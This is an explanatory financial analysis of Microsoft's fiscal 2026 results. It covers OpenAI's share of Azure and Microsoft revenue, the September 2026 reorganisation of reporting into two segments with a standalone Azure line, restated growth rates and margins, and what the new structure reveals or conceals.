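The $24.1 billion excludes gains on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which Microsoft reports under other income and which do not add to Azure's revenue. Microsoft recorded net gains of $6.5 billion from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, after net losses of $4.8 billion the year before. The 2026 gains came mainly from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025.

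The $6.0 billion that OpenAI had not yet paid looks normal. OpenAI's purchases over the year were $24.1 billion, so the debt equals 91 days of average purchases (6.0 ÷ 24.1 × 365). For Microsoft as a whole, short-term customer debts of $80.9 billion equal 89 days of its $331.8 billion revenue. OpenAI's purchases were also rising, so its debt represented fewer than 91 days of purchases at the latest rate.

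On the day that it filed the report, Microsoft also told investors that nearly 90% of its Microsoft Cloud revenue came from customers outside frontier-model companies. The two figures fit together, but OpenAI's importance depends heavily on the total chosen for comparison:

| Compared with FY26 revenue of | Total | OpenAI's $24.1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All of Microsoft | $331.8 billion | 7.3% |
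| Microsoft Cloud | $214.4 billion | At most 11.2% |
| Azure (new definition) | $101.9 billion | At most 23.7% |
| Microsoft's AI business (Bloomberg's estimate) | About $34 billion | About 70% |

The Azure and Microsoft Cloud percentages are maximums because Microsoft may record some of the money, such as part of the revenue share, elsewhere. If all of it counts as Microsoft Cloud revenue, OpenAI accounts for nearly all of what the frontier-model companies paid, and Anthropic and the others account for very little.

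Microsoft's "nearly 90%" figure was accurate but is of little use for understanding Azure, because more than half of Microsoft Cloud revenue comes from Microsoft 365 and other products. The 24% limit is more useful for that purpose.

### How Bloomberg reached 70%

The most widely quoted figure is Bloomberg's estimate that OpenAI accounted for "more than half, and likely about 70%" of Microsoft's AI sales in fiscal 2026. Zitron (2026) quotes Bloomberg's method in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%*. Microsoft doesn't publish its total AI revenue for the year, so Bloomberg estimated it, starting from the April earnings call, where Microsoft (2026) said its AI business had passed an annual run rate of $37 billion, up 123%.

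Bloomberg's total of roughly $34 billion is easy to reproduce:

1. A run rate of $37 billion is 37 ÷ 4 = $9.25 billion for the March quarter.
2. Growth of 123% a year is 2.23^(1/4) = 1.222, or about 22% a quarter.
3. Going back from March gives $7.6 billion for the December quarter and $6.2 billion for the September quarter. Going forward gives $11.3 billion for the June quarter.
4. The year's total is 6.2 + 7.6 + 9.25 + 11.3 = $34.3 billion, and 24.1 ÷ 34.3 = 70%.

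Some of these inputs come from Microsoft and some are assumptions:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI | Microsoft's annual report |
| AI run rate above $37 billion, up 123% | Microsoft's April call |
| AI revenue grew steadily all year, and as fast after March as before | Assumption |
| All revenue from OpenAI counts as AI revenue | Assumption |

The steady-growth assumption has only a modest effect on the result. If the $37 billion was March revenue multiplied by twelve, the same method gives about $32 billion for the year, and OpenAI's share rises to 75%. Dividing by the $37 billion run rate, as Zitron also tries, gives 65%. OpenAI's share would fall below half only if AI revenue had exceeded $48.2 billion, which is unlikely given a run rate of about $37 billion in March.

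The other assumption is less secure, because OpenAI also rents ordinary computing. In July, Nadella named it among the customers using Cobalt, Microsoft's general-purpose processor. If Microsoft leaves revenue from ordinary computing out of its AI total, OpenAI's true share of the AI business is lower than 70%.

Bloomberg's "more than half" is therefore fairly safe, and 70% is a reasonable central estimate. That 70% is a share of AI sales, which are much smaller than Azure's revenue. Even if all $34 billion were Azure revenue, about two thirds of Azure's revenue came from other services ((101.9 − 34) ÷ 101.9 = 67%).

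### OpenAI passes 10% of Microsoft's revenue

US companies must disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of their revenue. In its accounts for the March 2026 quarter, Microsoft (2026) reported that no customer accounted for more than 10%, so OpenAI brought in at most about $8.3 billion of that quarter's $82.9 billion revenue.

Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter, about 11% of its total revenue, according to the quarterly filing reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

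OpenAI's maximum possible share of Azure's revenue also rose, from 24% in fiscal 2026 to 30% in the same quarter ($10 billion ÷ $33.2 billion). The Azure figure comes from *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026).

### How much of the growth

Calculating OpenAI's share of Azure's growth also requires its fiscal 2025 payments, which Microsoft has not published. The investment bank Stifel estimated in July 2026 that OpenAI supplied about half of Azure's growth in fiscal 2026. Half of that year's $29.3 billion growth is $14.7 billion. If all of OpenAI's payments counted as Azure revenue, then by that estimate they rose by $14.7 billion to $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026, from about $9.4 billion in fiscal 2025.

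The figure for September 2026 allows a check on this. If OpenAI's payments grew by the same percentage every quarter, growth of 24% a quarter fits both published numbers. Counting back from $10 billion gives $8.1 billion, $6.5 billion, $5.2 billion and $4.2 billion for the four quarters of fiscal 2026, a total of $24.0 billion. That rate also keeps OpenAI below 10% of Microsoft's revenue in March 2026, as it should. Counting back four more quarters gives about $10.2 billion for fiscal 2025.

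That is close to the $9.4 billion implied by Stifel's estimate. The $10 billion is rounded, so it could be anywhere from $9.5 billion to $10.5 billion. That would give a range of $11.2 billion to $9.4 billion for fiscal 2025, and OpenAI's part of Azure's growth would be between 44% and 50%. The range could be somewhat wider because payments may not have grown so evenly, particularly with a new contract halfway through the period.

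The next table shows the results for other estimates of Azure's revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2025. The last column compares Azure's revenue without OpenAI in fiscal 2026, 101.9 − 24.1 = $77.8 billion, with the same figure a year earlier. Stifel's estimate of $9.4 billion gives 77.8 ÷ (72.6 − 9.4) = 1.23, or growth of 23%.

| OpenAI's payments in FY25 | Its part of Azure's growth | Growth of the rest of Azure |
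|---|---|---|
| $5.0 billion | 65% | 15% |
| $9.4 billion (Stifel) | 50% | 23% |
| $10.2 billion (steady growth) | 47% | 25% |
| $15.0 billion | 31% | 35% |

Microsoft reports that Azure as a whole grew 40%, but in the two middle rows, spending by Azure's other customers grew only 23% to 25%. That is still fast on a base of more than $60 billion.

Azure might have grown by more than a quarter if OpenAI had gone elsewhere, because other customers would probably have taken some of the machines that OpenAI used. Throughout the year, customers wanted more capacity than Microsoft could supply, and Hood said in July that Microsoft quickly sold any extra capacity it could free up. But Microsoft might have built fewer data centres without such a large customer.

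### How risky the dependence is

Zitron takes the harshest view. He puts Microsoft's capital expenditure since the start of 2022 at $261.3 billion and argues that the company spent it to prop up a single client. This goes too far, because the money also paid for ordinary cloud servers, Microsoft's own AI products and research, and replacements for old equipment, and about 93% of the company's fiscal 2026 revenue came from other customers. But it is reasonable to worry, as Zitron does, that if OpenAI ran into trouble, Microsoft would have data centres it had already paid for and fewer customers to fill them.

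Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said that the more of the money comes from services sold to OpenAI, rather than reflecting the benefit of Microsoft's own investment, "the more favorably I'm going to look at it". On that view, a large computing bill reflects ordinary demand from a fast-growing customer.

Some investors also suspect that AI companies pay their suppliers partly with money that came from those suppliers. That can explain little of the $24.1 billion. By June 2026, Microsoft had provided OpenAI with $11.9 billion over the whole partnership, less than half of what OpenAI paid Microsoft in that one year. Only about $0.2 billion of Microsoft's funding came after December 2025, when the total was $11.7 billion according to Game Industry Library (2026). OpenAI must have paid nearly all of its recent bills with money from its own sales and other investors.

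Microsoft's main reply is that it has many other customers. When Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies asked in January about OpenAI's 45% share of the backlog, Hood pointed to the other 55%, "roughly $350 billion", which came from many industries and countries and had grown 28%.

On the same call, Hood said Microsoft's contracts with some of its largest customers covered the entire useful life of the AI chips involved. These contracts protect Microsoft if demand falls or newer chips make the old ones less attractive, but they offer much less protection if OpenAI runs out of money.

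In July, Hood added that Azure's infrastructure was "pretty fungible", meaning that Microsoft could use the same machines for other models and customers. She also said that Microsoft could slow its chip purchases if demand weakened. While customers are short of capacity, Microsoft could quickly rent the machines OpenAI uses to others. But OpenAI would be most likely to miss its payments after a general fall in demand for AI, when other buyers would also be scarce.

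The direct accounting loss from such a failure would be manageable. In June 2026, Microsoft's accounts valued all of its equity-method investments, including its stake in OpenAI, at $12.0 billion. Writing off that amount and the $6.0 billion of unpaid bills would cost $18.0 billion, or 11% of the year's pre-tax income of $165.9 billion. Shareholders would probably lose more, because the stake's market value is far above its value in the accounts and Azure would lose the customer behind about half of its recent growth.

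## 2 September 2026: two segments and a narrower Azure

Microsoft published the new structure after US markets closed on 2 September 2026, in a presentation furnished to the SEC. It cut its three segments to two, changed the product lines within them and gave Azure its own line. The new structure applied from 1 July, the start of the quarter then under way.

### Old and new segments

The table shows both structures, with revenue for fiscal 2026 as Microsoft calculated it under each:

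| Structure | Segment | FY26 revenue | Product and service lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Productivity and Business Processes | $140.0 billion | Microsoft 365 commercial; Microsoft 365 consumer; LinkedIn; Dynamics |
| Old | Intelligent Cloud | $137.8 billion | Server products and cloud services (including Azure); Enterprise and partner services |
| Old | More Personal Computing | $54.1 billion | Windows and devices; Xbox; Search advertising |
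| New | Agents and Infra | $268.1 billion | Azure; Microsoft 365 cloud; Productivity and server licensing; Industry solutions; Frontier and support services |
| New | Devices and Consumer | $63.7 billion | Search and advertising; Xbox; Windows OEM and devices |

Agents and Infra combines nearly all of the first two old segments. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting* describes it as containing everything in them, but together they had revenue of 139,996 + 137,791 = $277,787 million, and Agents and Infra has $268,127 million. The $9,660 million difference is about half of LinkedIn's revenue, which went to Devices and Consumer.

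There was more movement between product lines:

| New line | FY26 revenue ($ million) | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 101,938 | The old "Azure and other cloud services", without GitHub, other developer services, Security Copilot or healthcare |
| Microsoft 365 cloud | 100,299 | Commercial and consumer subscriptions, plus GitHub, other developer services and Security Copilot |
| Productivity and server licensing | 37,285 | Licences for Office, Windows Server, SQL Server and other software that customers run themselves |
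| Search and advertising | 24,835 | The old search advertising line, plus LinkedIn's advertising and Premium subscriptions |
| Xbox | 21,790 | Unchanged |
| Industry solutions | 20,345 | Dynamics, healthcare, and LinkedIn's products for recruiters and sales staff |
| Windows OEM and devices | 17,087 | Windows licences sold to PC makers, and devices such as Surface |
| Frontier and support services | 8,260 | The old "Enterprise and partner services" under a new name |

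Microsoft moved Security Copilot, an AI assistant for people who defend computer networks, to Microsoft 365, along with the cloud version of GitHub and its other cloud services for programmers. The versions of GitHub and the developer tools that customers install on their own machines stayed within Productivity and server licensing. Microsoft used to count them under server products and now counts them with its Microsoft 365 licences.

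Nadella wrote that the changes make Azure "more purely our consumption-based platform and infrastructure business". That is accurate, but some Azure revenue may not be metered, because Microsoft's definition still lists virtual desktops (Windows computers that run in a data centre and appear on the user's screen) alongside consumption-based services.

### How Microsoft divided LinkedIn

LinkedIn lost its own revenue line, but the old and new accounts overlap for two years, so its two parts can be worked out. The only additions to the search line were LinkedIn Marketing Solutions, which sells advertising, and LinkedIn Premium, a subscription for individual members. In fiscal 2026, in millions of dollars:

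1. Search and advertising rose from 15,176 to 24,835, so 24,835 − 15,176 = 9,659 came from LinkedIn.
2. LinkedIn's total revenue was 19,817, so the other 19,817 − 9,659 = 10,158 went to Industry solutions.
3. Industry solutions had revenue of 20,345. Subtracting LinkedIn's 10,158 and the 9,006 from Dynamics leaves 1,181 for healthcare.

The segment totals confirm the first step, because Devices and Consumer is $9,660 million larger than More Personal Computing was. The $1 million difference comes from rounding and a tiny amount of revenue from the old "Other" line. The healthcare figure is less certain, because it would include any small transfer that Microsoft left out of its presentation.

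The same steps work for fiscal 2025, which gives growth rates that Microsoft does not publish:

| Part ($ million) | FY25 | FY26 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn advertising and Premium | 8,293 | 9,659 | 16.5% |
| LinkedIn products for recruiters and sales staff | 9,519 | 10,158 | 6.7% |
| LinkedIn in total | 17,812 | 19,817 | 11.3% |
| Healthcare, cloud and on-premises | 1,071 | 1,181 | 10.3% |

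The part of LinkedIn that went to Devices and Consumer was growing more than twice as fast as the part that stayed with the business software. 杨 wrote that most of LinkedIn's growth would go to the advertising line. The figures support this, since that line received 49% of LinkedIn's revenue but 68% of its dollar growth (1,366 ÷ 2,005).

### How much revenue left Azure

Microsoft did not say how much revenue it took out of Azure. The annual figures from July 2025 and July 2026, which used the old definition, give a minimum:

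- Fiscal 2025: more than $75.0 billion under the old definition, and $72.6 billion under the new one. At least $2.4 billion left.
- Fiscal 2026: at least $105.4 billion under the old definition, allowing for rounding in the 41% growth rate, and $101.9 billion under the new one. At least $3.4 billion left.

If growth were exactly 41%, the second figure would be $3.8 billion. Both calculations assume that Microsoft applied the old definition the same way in both years and measured the 41% from the total it had announced as "more than $75 billion".

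The true amounts are probably higher, because $75 billion was a minimum. Each extra $1 billion in the fiscal 2025 total adds about $1.4 billion to the amount that left Azure in fiscal 2026. Azure's revenue under the old definition was probably below $110 billion, so the amount that left was at most roughly $8.1 billion (110 − 101.9). The new Azure is therefore between 3% and 7% smaller than the old one.

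Healthcare accounts for at most $1.18 billion of the $3.44 billion transferred in fiscal 2026, and less if some healthcare revenue came from software on customers' own machines. GitHub, the other developer services and Security Copilot must therefore have generated at least $2.26 billion in cloud revenue that year.

### The effect on growth rates

Microsoft recalculated its growth rates for fiscal 2026 under the new definitions:

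| Measure | As first reported | Restated |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, full year | 41% | 40% |
| Azure, June quarter | 43% | 42% |
| Microsoft 365 commercial cloud, full year | 17% | 18% |
| Microsoft 365 commercial cloud, June quarter | 14% | 16% |
| Microsoft 365 commercial seats, full year | 6% | 7% |
| Search and advertising, full year | 12% | 14% |

The seat count rose faster because it now includes GitHub's paying users. The search rates exclude what Microsoft pays the websites and partners that carry its ads.

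The change in Azure's annual growth may be much smaller than it looks in the table. The restated revenue gives a rate of (101,938 ÷ 72,610) − 1 = 40.4%, and the old rate was between 40.5% and 41.5%, so the difference is between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. For the June quarter, the restated rate is 42.0% and the difference is between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

Moving the products out lowered Azure's growth rate slightly, so as a group they must have been growing faster than Azure. If they had been growing 30% a year, the move would have raised the growth rates of both Azure and Microsoft 365, because 30% is below Azure's average and above Microsoft 365's. Healthcare as a whole grew only about 10%, so the developer and security products probably grew a good deal faster than 41%.

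This counts against the suspicion that Microsoft chose the new definition to make Azure look better. The August 2024 redefinition did make Azure look better, whatever its purpose, by raising its growth forecast from 28–29% to 33%, according to TechBullion's *Microsoft Updates Its Reporting Framework To Enhance Insight Into Cloud Usage*. In 2026 Microsoft moved Azure further towards metered services only and accepted a slightly lower growth rate. The change helped Microsoft 365 most, raising its reported growth for the June quarter by two points.

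### The forecast

On 29 July Microsoft had given investors a forecast for July to September under the old structure. In September it converted the forecast to the new one and described the changes as "mechanical adjustments only". The company total stayed the same at both ends of the range, in billions of dollars:

- Low end: 36.70 + 40.95 + 12.20 = 89.85 for the three old segments, and 75.15 + 14.70 = 89.85 for the two new ones.
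- High end: 37.00 + 41.25 + 12.70 = 90.95 for the old segments, and 75.75 + 15.20 = 90.95 for the new ones.

Both ends of the forecast range for Devices and Consumer are $2.5 billion higher than they were for More Personal Computing. The difference is Microsoft's forecast for the part of LinkedIn that moved, which had revenue of $2,245 million (5,942 − 3,697) in the same quarter of 2025. The forecast therefore implied growth of about 11%.

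Microsoft changed its forecast for Azure's constant-currency growth from "approximately 45%" to 44–45%. It expected the same sales as before, and Azure's forecast changed only because Microsoft now counted some fast-growing products elsewhere. The forecast for Microsoft 365 commercial cloud growth rose from about 15% to about 17% for the same reason.

Investors could now also convert the Azure growth forecast into dollars. Azure's restated revenue for the September 2025 quarter was $22.384 billion, so growth of 44% to 45% meant revenue of $32.2 billion (22.384 × 1.44) to $32.5 billion (22.384 × 1.45). Microsoft expected exchange rates to reduce growth by less than one percentage point, or at most about $0.2 billion in revenue.

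Pearl (2026), in *Microsoft, Famous for Culty Jargon, Is Naming Half Its Organization*, wrongly reported the $75 billion forecast for Agents and Infra as revenue for "the first quarter of next year". The forecast was for Microsoft's first fiscal quarter, which had only four weeks left.

### Why Microsoft made the change

Microsoft gave two reasons for the changes. Nadella wrote that AI was "blurring the boundaries between our products" and changing Microsoft's business models, and that the accounts should reflect how the company now operated. That is a reason for merging segments. The reason for publishing Azure's revenue came from Neilson, the head of investor relations, who said that Azure had become large enough for more transparency. Microsoft could have made either change without the other, for example by giving Azure its own line inside Intelligent Cloud and keeping all three segments.

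Some evidence supports Nadella's reason. GitHub and Microsoft 365 both sell AI assistants to paying users, so it makes sense to count them together, and Nadella argued that customers increasingly buy a whole task rather than one application. But the new boundary also splits products. Microsoft counts Windows licences sold to PC makers under Devices and Consumer, and the cloud part of its Windows subscriptions for businesses under Microsoft 365. Pearl asked whether Microsoft 365 and Windows were really so separate.

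Nadella's reason also doesn't explain the timing very well, because Microsoft says much the same whenever it changes its segments, and the accounting rules practically require it to. In 2024 it said it was aligning its reports with how it managed its businesses, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft Rejigs Reporting on Business Units, Offers Clarity on AI Benefits*. It had given a similar explanation in 2015.

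Many observers attributed the disclosure to pressure from investors. 杨 described it as a concession to years of criticism from Wall Street, and Thurrott quotes Bloomberg saying much the same. Thurrott himself doubts that Wall Street had pressed very hard, and complains of "softball questions" on Microsoft's earnings calls. Still, Ballmer's complaint in 2015 and the calls for disclosure after the Activision case show that the criticism was real.

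It is harder to show that the criticism caused the change. Microsoft had resisted it for eleven years, so something else must have prompted the change in 2026, most likely the cost of AI. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on equipment in fiscal 2026, according to Arshad (2026), in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*. For the September quarter, it forecast capital expenditure of more than $50 billion, over one and a half times the roughly $32 billion in revenue it expected from Azure. A company spending that much has good reason to show how much revenue it is getting. This is an inference from the figures, and Microsoft has not given it as a reason.

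The name "Agents and Infra" suggests that Microsoft also wanted investors to see it as an AI company. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence.) 杨 read the name as a statement of strategy, and Nadella writes about AI throughout his note, starting in the first sentence. The name describes the segment rather loosely. Traditional software licences brought in $37.3 billion in fiscal 2026, more than Bloomberg's estimate of about $34 billion for Microsoft's entire AI business.

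Two other possible motives have no direct evidence behind them:

- **European regulation.** The Next Web's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026) pointed out that the narrower Azure is close to the business that the European Commission was considering for stricter rules. The article found nothing to connect the two, and noted that segment changes of this size take many months to prepare.
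- **Hiding profit margins.** Microsoft stopped reporting costs and margins for the three old segments, as Techzine noted. Less information about profit was certainly an effect of the merger, but nothing shows that it was the aim.

### Whether Microsoft reorganised the company too

Some reports treated the announcement as a reorganisation. Pearl wrote that Microsoft's organisation chart "will have just two hip, young divisions". MediaPost's *Microsoft Changes Reporting Structure To Reflect Shift To AI* (2026) told advertisers that Microsoft was unifying its advertising businesses into "one consumer technology stack". Microsoft made the narrower claim that the new reporting structure brought those businesses together and reflected their shared economics. The presentation did not name a head for either segment or announce any change of staff.

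Microsoft did reorganise its management in 2026, but in separate steps, most of which concerned Office and Copilot, its AI assistant:

- **March:** Rajesh Jha, who ran the group responsible for both Microsoft 365 and Windows, announced his retirement. Four executives would take over his duties and report directly to Nadella, according to *Microsoft shuffles leadership as Copilot and AI agents reshape its core products* (2026).
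- **17 March:** Microsoft combined the teams for the commercial and consumer versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, as Reuters' *Microsoft unifies Copilot commercial and consumer product teams in unit rejig* (2026) reported. This left Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, free to concentrate on building new models.
- **July:** Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs as it restructured around AI. It insisted that AI was not replacing the people affected, according to Betz (2026), in *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'*.
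- **October:** Ryan Roslansky, whose group covered LinkedIn, Office, Outlook and Teams, announced that he would leave. The heads of Office and Teams began to report to Charles Lamanna, one of the four executives who had taken over from Jha, as Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, explained.

Jha's departure fits the new segments best. He was due to move to an advisory role on 1 July, according to CRN's *Microsoft Reorganizes Copilot Team, Names Jacob Andreou EVP Reporting To CEO Nadella*. The new structure took effect the same day. Until then, one executive below Nadella had been responsible for both Microsoft 365 and Windows. Afterwards nobody below Nadella was responsible for both, and the two products' main revenue lines were in different segments.

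LinkedIn is the clearest counterexample. Its revenue is now divided almost equally between the two segments, but Millward reported in October that its leadership remained intact under chief executive Dan Shapero.

The September announcement changed how Microsoft groups its results, while the changes to jobs and teams came before and after it. Microsoft also told the SEC that it would "manage its operations" under the new structure. Under the accounting rules, this means that Nadella now regularly reviews results for two segments instead of three, which doesn't require any change in who reports to whom.

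### The share price

Microsoft's shares closed down 0.84% on 2 September, before the announcement. They were up 0.32% in after-hours trading when 杨 reported on the announcement. *Microsoft Prepares to Disclose Standalone Azure Cloud Revenues in Major Reporting Overhaul* (Raghunath, 2026) gives the share price that day as $497, so the rise was worth about 497 × 0.0032 = $1.59 a share, and moves of that size happen on most days without any news.

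One would expect a small reaction, because the company's past revenue, past profit and forecast were unchanged. The new Azure figure was also close to what outsiders could already work out from the annual totals and growth rates published in July.

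## What the restated accounts reveal and what they no longer show

Microsoft recalculated two years of results under the new structure, giving investors eight quarters of Azure revenue up to June 2026. Azure became the company's largest product line early in 2026 and supplied well over half of that fiscal year's growth. But Microsoft stopped publishing costs for Intelligent Cloud, the old segment that included Azure, after the segment's gross margin had fallen for two years. Critics could argue that the new structure conceals what the company's cloud business costs.

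### Eight quarters of Azure revenue

The revenue figures come from Microsoft's September presentation. Microsoft did not restate fiscal 2024, so the growth rates for fiscal 2025 come from its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* and use the old, wider definition of Azure.

| Quarter | Azure revenue ($ million) | Added since the previous quarter | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 16,021 | – | 33% (old definition) |
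| October–December 2024 | 17,337 | 1,316 | 31% (old definition) |
| January–March 2025 | 18,540 | 1,203 | 33% (old definition) |
| April–June 2025 | 20,712 | 2,172 | 39% (old definition) |
| July–September 2025 | 22,384 | 1,672 | 39.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 24,129 | 1,745 | 39.2% |
| January–March 2026 | 26,008 | 1,879 | 40.3% |
| April–June 2026 | 29,417 | 3,409 | 42.0% |

Azure revenue rose 84% over the seven quarters after the first (29,417 ÷ 16,021 = 1.84), an average of 9.1% a quarter. The quarterly increases look less smooth than the annual growth rates. Quarterly revenue increased almost as much in the June 2026 quarter as in the previous two quarters combined.

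Azure's quarterly revenue growth rose from 8% in the March quarter to 13% in the June quarter, partly because Azure mostly bills by use and the March quarter is the shortest, with 90 days. Revenue per day was $262 million in the December 2025 quarter (24,129 ÷ 92), $289 million in the March quarter (26,008 ÷ 90) and $323 million in the June quarter (29,417 ÷ 91). Measured per day, growth rose much less, from 10% to 12%. On Microsoft's July call, Hood credited the strong June quarter to more efficient use of existing processors and earlier delivery of new ones.

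Azure revenue overtook Microsoft 365 cloud revenue in the March 2026 quarter, at $26.0 billion against $25.4 billion. A year earlier, Azure had been $2.4 billion behind. Azure's share of Microsoft's revenue rose from 26% in fiscal 2025 to 31% in fiscal 2026.

Azure's part in the growth was larger still:

- Microsoft's revenue rose by 331,839 − 281,724 = $50,115 million.
- Azure's rose by 101,938 − 72,610 = $29,328 million, which is 59% of the increase.
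- The rest of Microsoft grew from $209,114 million to $229,901 million, or 9.9%.

So a company that reported 18% growth consisted of one business growing 40% and others that together grew 10%.

The restated series goes back only to July 2024, which supports a complaint by Paul Thurrott, a longtime writer on Microsoft and a critic of its reporting, that the change makes accurate comparisons with the past impossible. The old growth rates still allow a decent estimate for one earlier year. Dividing each fiscal 2025 quarter's revenue by one plus its year-over-year growth rate gives 12.0 + 13.2 + 13.9 + 14.9 = $54 billion for fiscal 2024. The definitions differ slightly, so the total could be off by a few hundred million dollars. Going further back is much harder, because Microsoft also redefined Azure in August 2024.

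### Margins before and after the merger

For the two years that Microsoft restated, readers can compare the old segments with the new one. Productivity and Business Processes, the old segment that held Office and LinkedIn, supplied the other half of the merger:

| Segment | Gross margin FY25 | Gross margin FY26 | Operating margin FY25 | Operating margin FY26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Cloud (old) | 62.2% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 41.3% |
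| Productivity and Business Processes (old) | 81.4% | 82.1% | 57.8% | 59.9% |
| Agents and Infra (new) | 72.0% | 69.6% | 50.7% | 50.9% |

Intelligent Cloud's gross margin fell by 4.2 percentage points in a year, while that of Agents and Infra fell by 2.4. The cloud segment's operating margin slipped under the old structure but improved slightly under the new one.

The businesses are the same in both versions of the accounts. The margin of a merged business is the average of its parts' margins, weighted by revenue. In fiscal 2026 Intelligent Cloud had 49.6% of the two old segments' combined revenue, so their combined gross margin was (0.496 × 58.0) + (0.504 × 82.1) = 70.2%. The half of LinkedIn that went to the consumer segment had a high margin, so removing it lowers the figure to 69.6%.

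The same averaging explains why the decline looks smaller. Before the LinkedIn adjustment, the combined margin fell from 72.4% to 70.2%, or about 2.3 points before rounding. That change has these parts:

- Intelligent Cloud's margin fell 4.2 points on roughly 48% of the revenue, which took away 2.0 points.
- The Office segment's margin rose 0.7 points on roughly 52% of the revenue, which added 0.4.
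- Intelligent Cloud's share of revenue rose by 2.8 points. Its margin was about 22 points lower than the other segment's, so this took away another 0.6.

If Azure grew faster than Office, the merged gross margin of Agents and Infra would fall even if neither business became less profitable. From fiscal 2027, when that margin falls, the segment accounts will not show whether the cause is faster growth in Azure or data centres becoming more expensive to run relative to sales.

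Intelligent Cloud's operating margin fell less than its gross margin, which makes the concealed decline look less alarming. In fiscal 2026, its cost of revenue rose 44% while revenue rose 30%. But operating expenses rose only 7%, falling from 20.2% of revenue to 16.7%, which offset most of the decline in gross margin. These savings can't continue to do so forever, because operating expenses are now much smaller than cost of revenue.

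### What the old segment could prove about Azure

Merging the segments also removed information that averages don't capture. Azure's costs can't exceed its segment's total costs, so the segment accounts set a minimum for Azure's profit.

If Azure had accounted for all of Intelligent Cloud's $57,876 million cost of revenue in fiscal 2026, its gross margin would have been (101,938 − 57,876) ÷ 101,938 = 43%. Its true margin must have been higher, because Windows Server, SQL Server, GitHub and the support business also cost something to provide. The same calculation with the whole cost of revenue of Agents and Infra, $81,417 million, gives a minimum of only 20%.

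The difference matters more for operating profit. Intelligent Cloud's total costs, including operating expenses, were $80,819 million (57,876 + 22,943). Azure's revenue was $21.1 billion more than that, so its operating margin was at least 21%. Agents and Infra had total costs of $131,762 million, which is more than Azure's revenue, so a reader with only the new accounts could not prove that Azure made an operating profit.

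These minimums depend on how Microsoft allocated shared costs between its segments, but they largely settle the old dispute between Google's staff and Wall Street over whether Azure was losing money. By fiscal 2026, Azure was clearly profitable under Microsoft's allocation.

Intelligent Cloud also helped show the cost of growth. Its revenue rose by $31.5 billion in fiscal 2026, and Azure under the new definition accounted for 93% of that. The segment's cost of revenue rose by $17.7 billion, or about 56 cents for each extra dollar of sales (17.7 ÷ 31.5). The year before, cost of revenue had averaged 38 cents per dollar of sales. In Agents and Infra, Azure accounts for only 59% of the revenue growth, and the increase in costs also includes Microsoft 365.

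### The consumer side

Revenue in More Personal Computing, the old segment for Windows, Xbox and search, fell 1% in fiscal 2026, from $54,649 million to $54,052 million. Revenue in Devices and Consumer, which has the same businesses plus LinkedIn's advertising and Premium subscriptions, rose 1%, from $62,941 million to $63,712 million. The added LinkedIn revenue grew by $1,368 million, which turned a $597 million decline into a $771 million increase.

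For Devices and Consumer, the new structure hides little about revenue but more about profit. Xbox still has its own revenue line, which fell 7%, and so do Windows and devices, which fell 1%. In the June 2026 quarter, operating income fell 14% in the old More Personal Computing segment and 6% in the new Devices and Consumer segment.

Comparing the two sets of accounts yields something Microsoft had not published before: a profit for about half of LinkedIn. Subtracting the old consumer segment from the new one gives these results, in millions of dollars:

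| Difference between the segments | FY25 | FY26 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 8,292 | 9,660 |
| Cost of revenue | 1,301 | 1,476 |
| Operating expenses | 3,443 | 3,698 |
| Operating income | 3,548 | 4,486 |
| Operating margin | 42.8% | 46.4% |

LinkedIn's advertising and subscriptions therefore brought in 15% of the new segment's revenue in fiscal 2026 and 24% of its operating income. The result would be less accurate if Microsoft changed how it assigned shared costs when it moved the business. Readers can work out a profit for LinkedIn Premium but not for Azure.

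Microsoft no longer gives separate growth rates for LinkedIn or for its Dynamics 365 business software. Growth in Dynamics 365 dropped from 22% in the March 2026 quarter to 13% in the June quarter. Growth in the wider industry solutions cloud, which now includes Dynamics 365, slowed only from 14% to 11%.

### Microsoft's case for one segment

Nadella argues that Microsoft builds and sells these products as one system. He wrote in Microsoft's presentation that the layers "are not separate opportunities but reinforce each other". A customer buys an AI agent in Microsoft 365, the agent uses an AI model, and the model runs in the same data centres that Azure rents out.

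Microsoft's operations support this in at least two ways. First, its own applications compete with Azure's customers for scarce machines. *microsoft q2 2026*, an account of the December 2025 quarter's results on the investment site The Fifth Person, reports management's statement that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all of Microsoft's new AI chips. Azure's published growth was 39%, and Microsoft had given some of the chips to Microsoft 365 and GitHub Copilot instead. Moving a chip from Azure to Office lowers Azure's revenue even if customer demand has not fallen, so a separate profit figure for Azure would swing with such decisions.

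Pricing changes have made the boundary between subscriptions and metered services less clear. Microsoft introduced usage-based billing for GitHub Copilot in June 2026 and for Cowork, an AI agent in Microsoft 365, in July. Both products belong to the line that Microsoft mainly sells by the seat.

This is a good argument for treating any profit figure for Azure with caution, but a weaker one for publishing less than before. Microsoft's applications and Azure's customers already shared data centres when the company reported Intelligent Cloud and the Office segment separately. It had to divide the costs between them every quarter, and investors could allow for that when reading the results. In September 2026 it calculated both old segments and the new one for the same eight quarters, so the work was feasible.

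Microsoft could answer that accounting rules require its reporting to follow its internal management structure, and that it now manages the two as one business. That may well be true, but the rules only set a minimum, and Microsoft voluntarily publishes other figures, including a gross margin for its cloud business.

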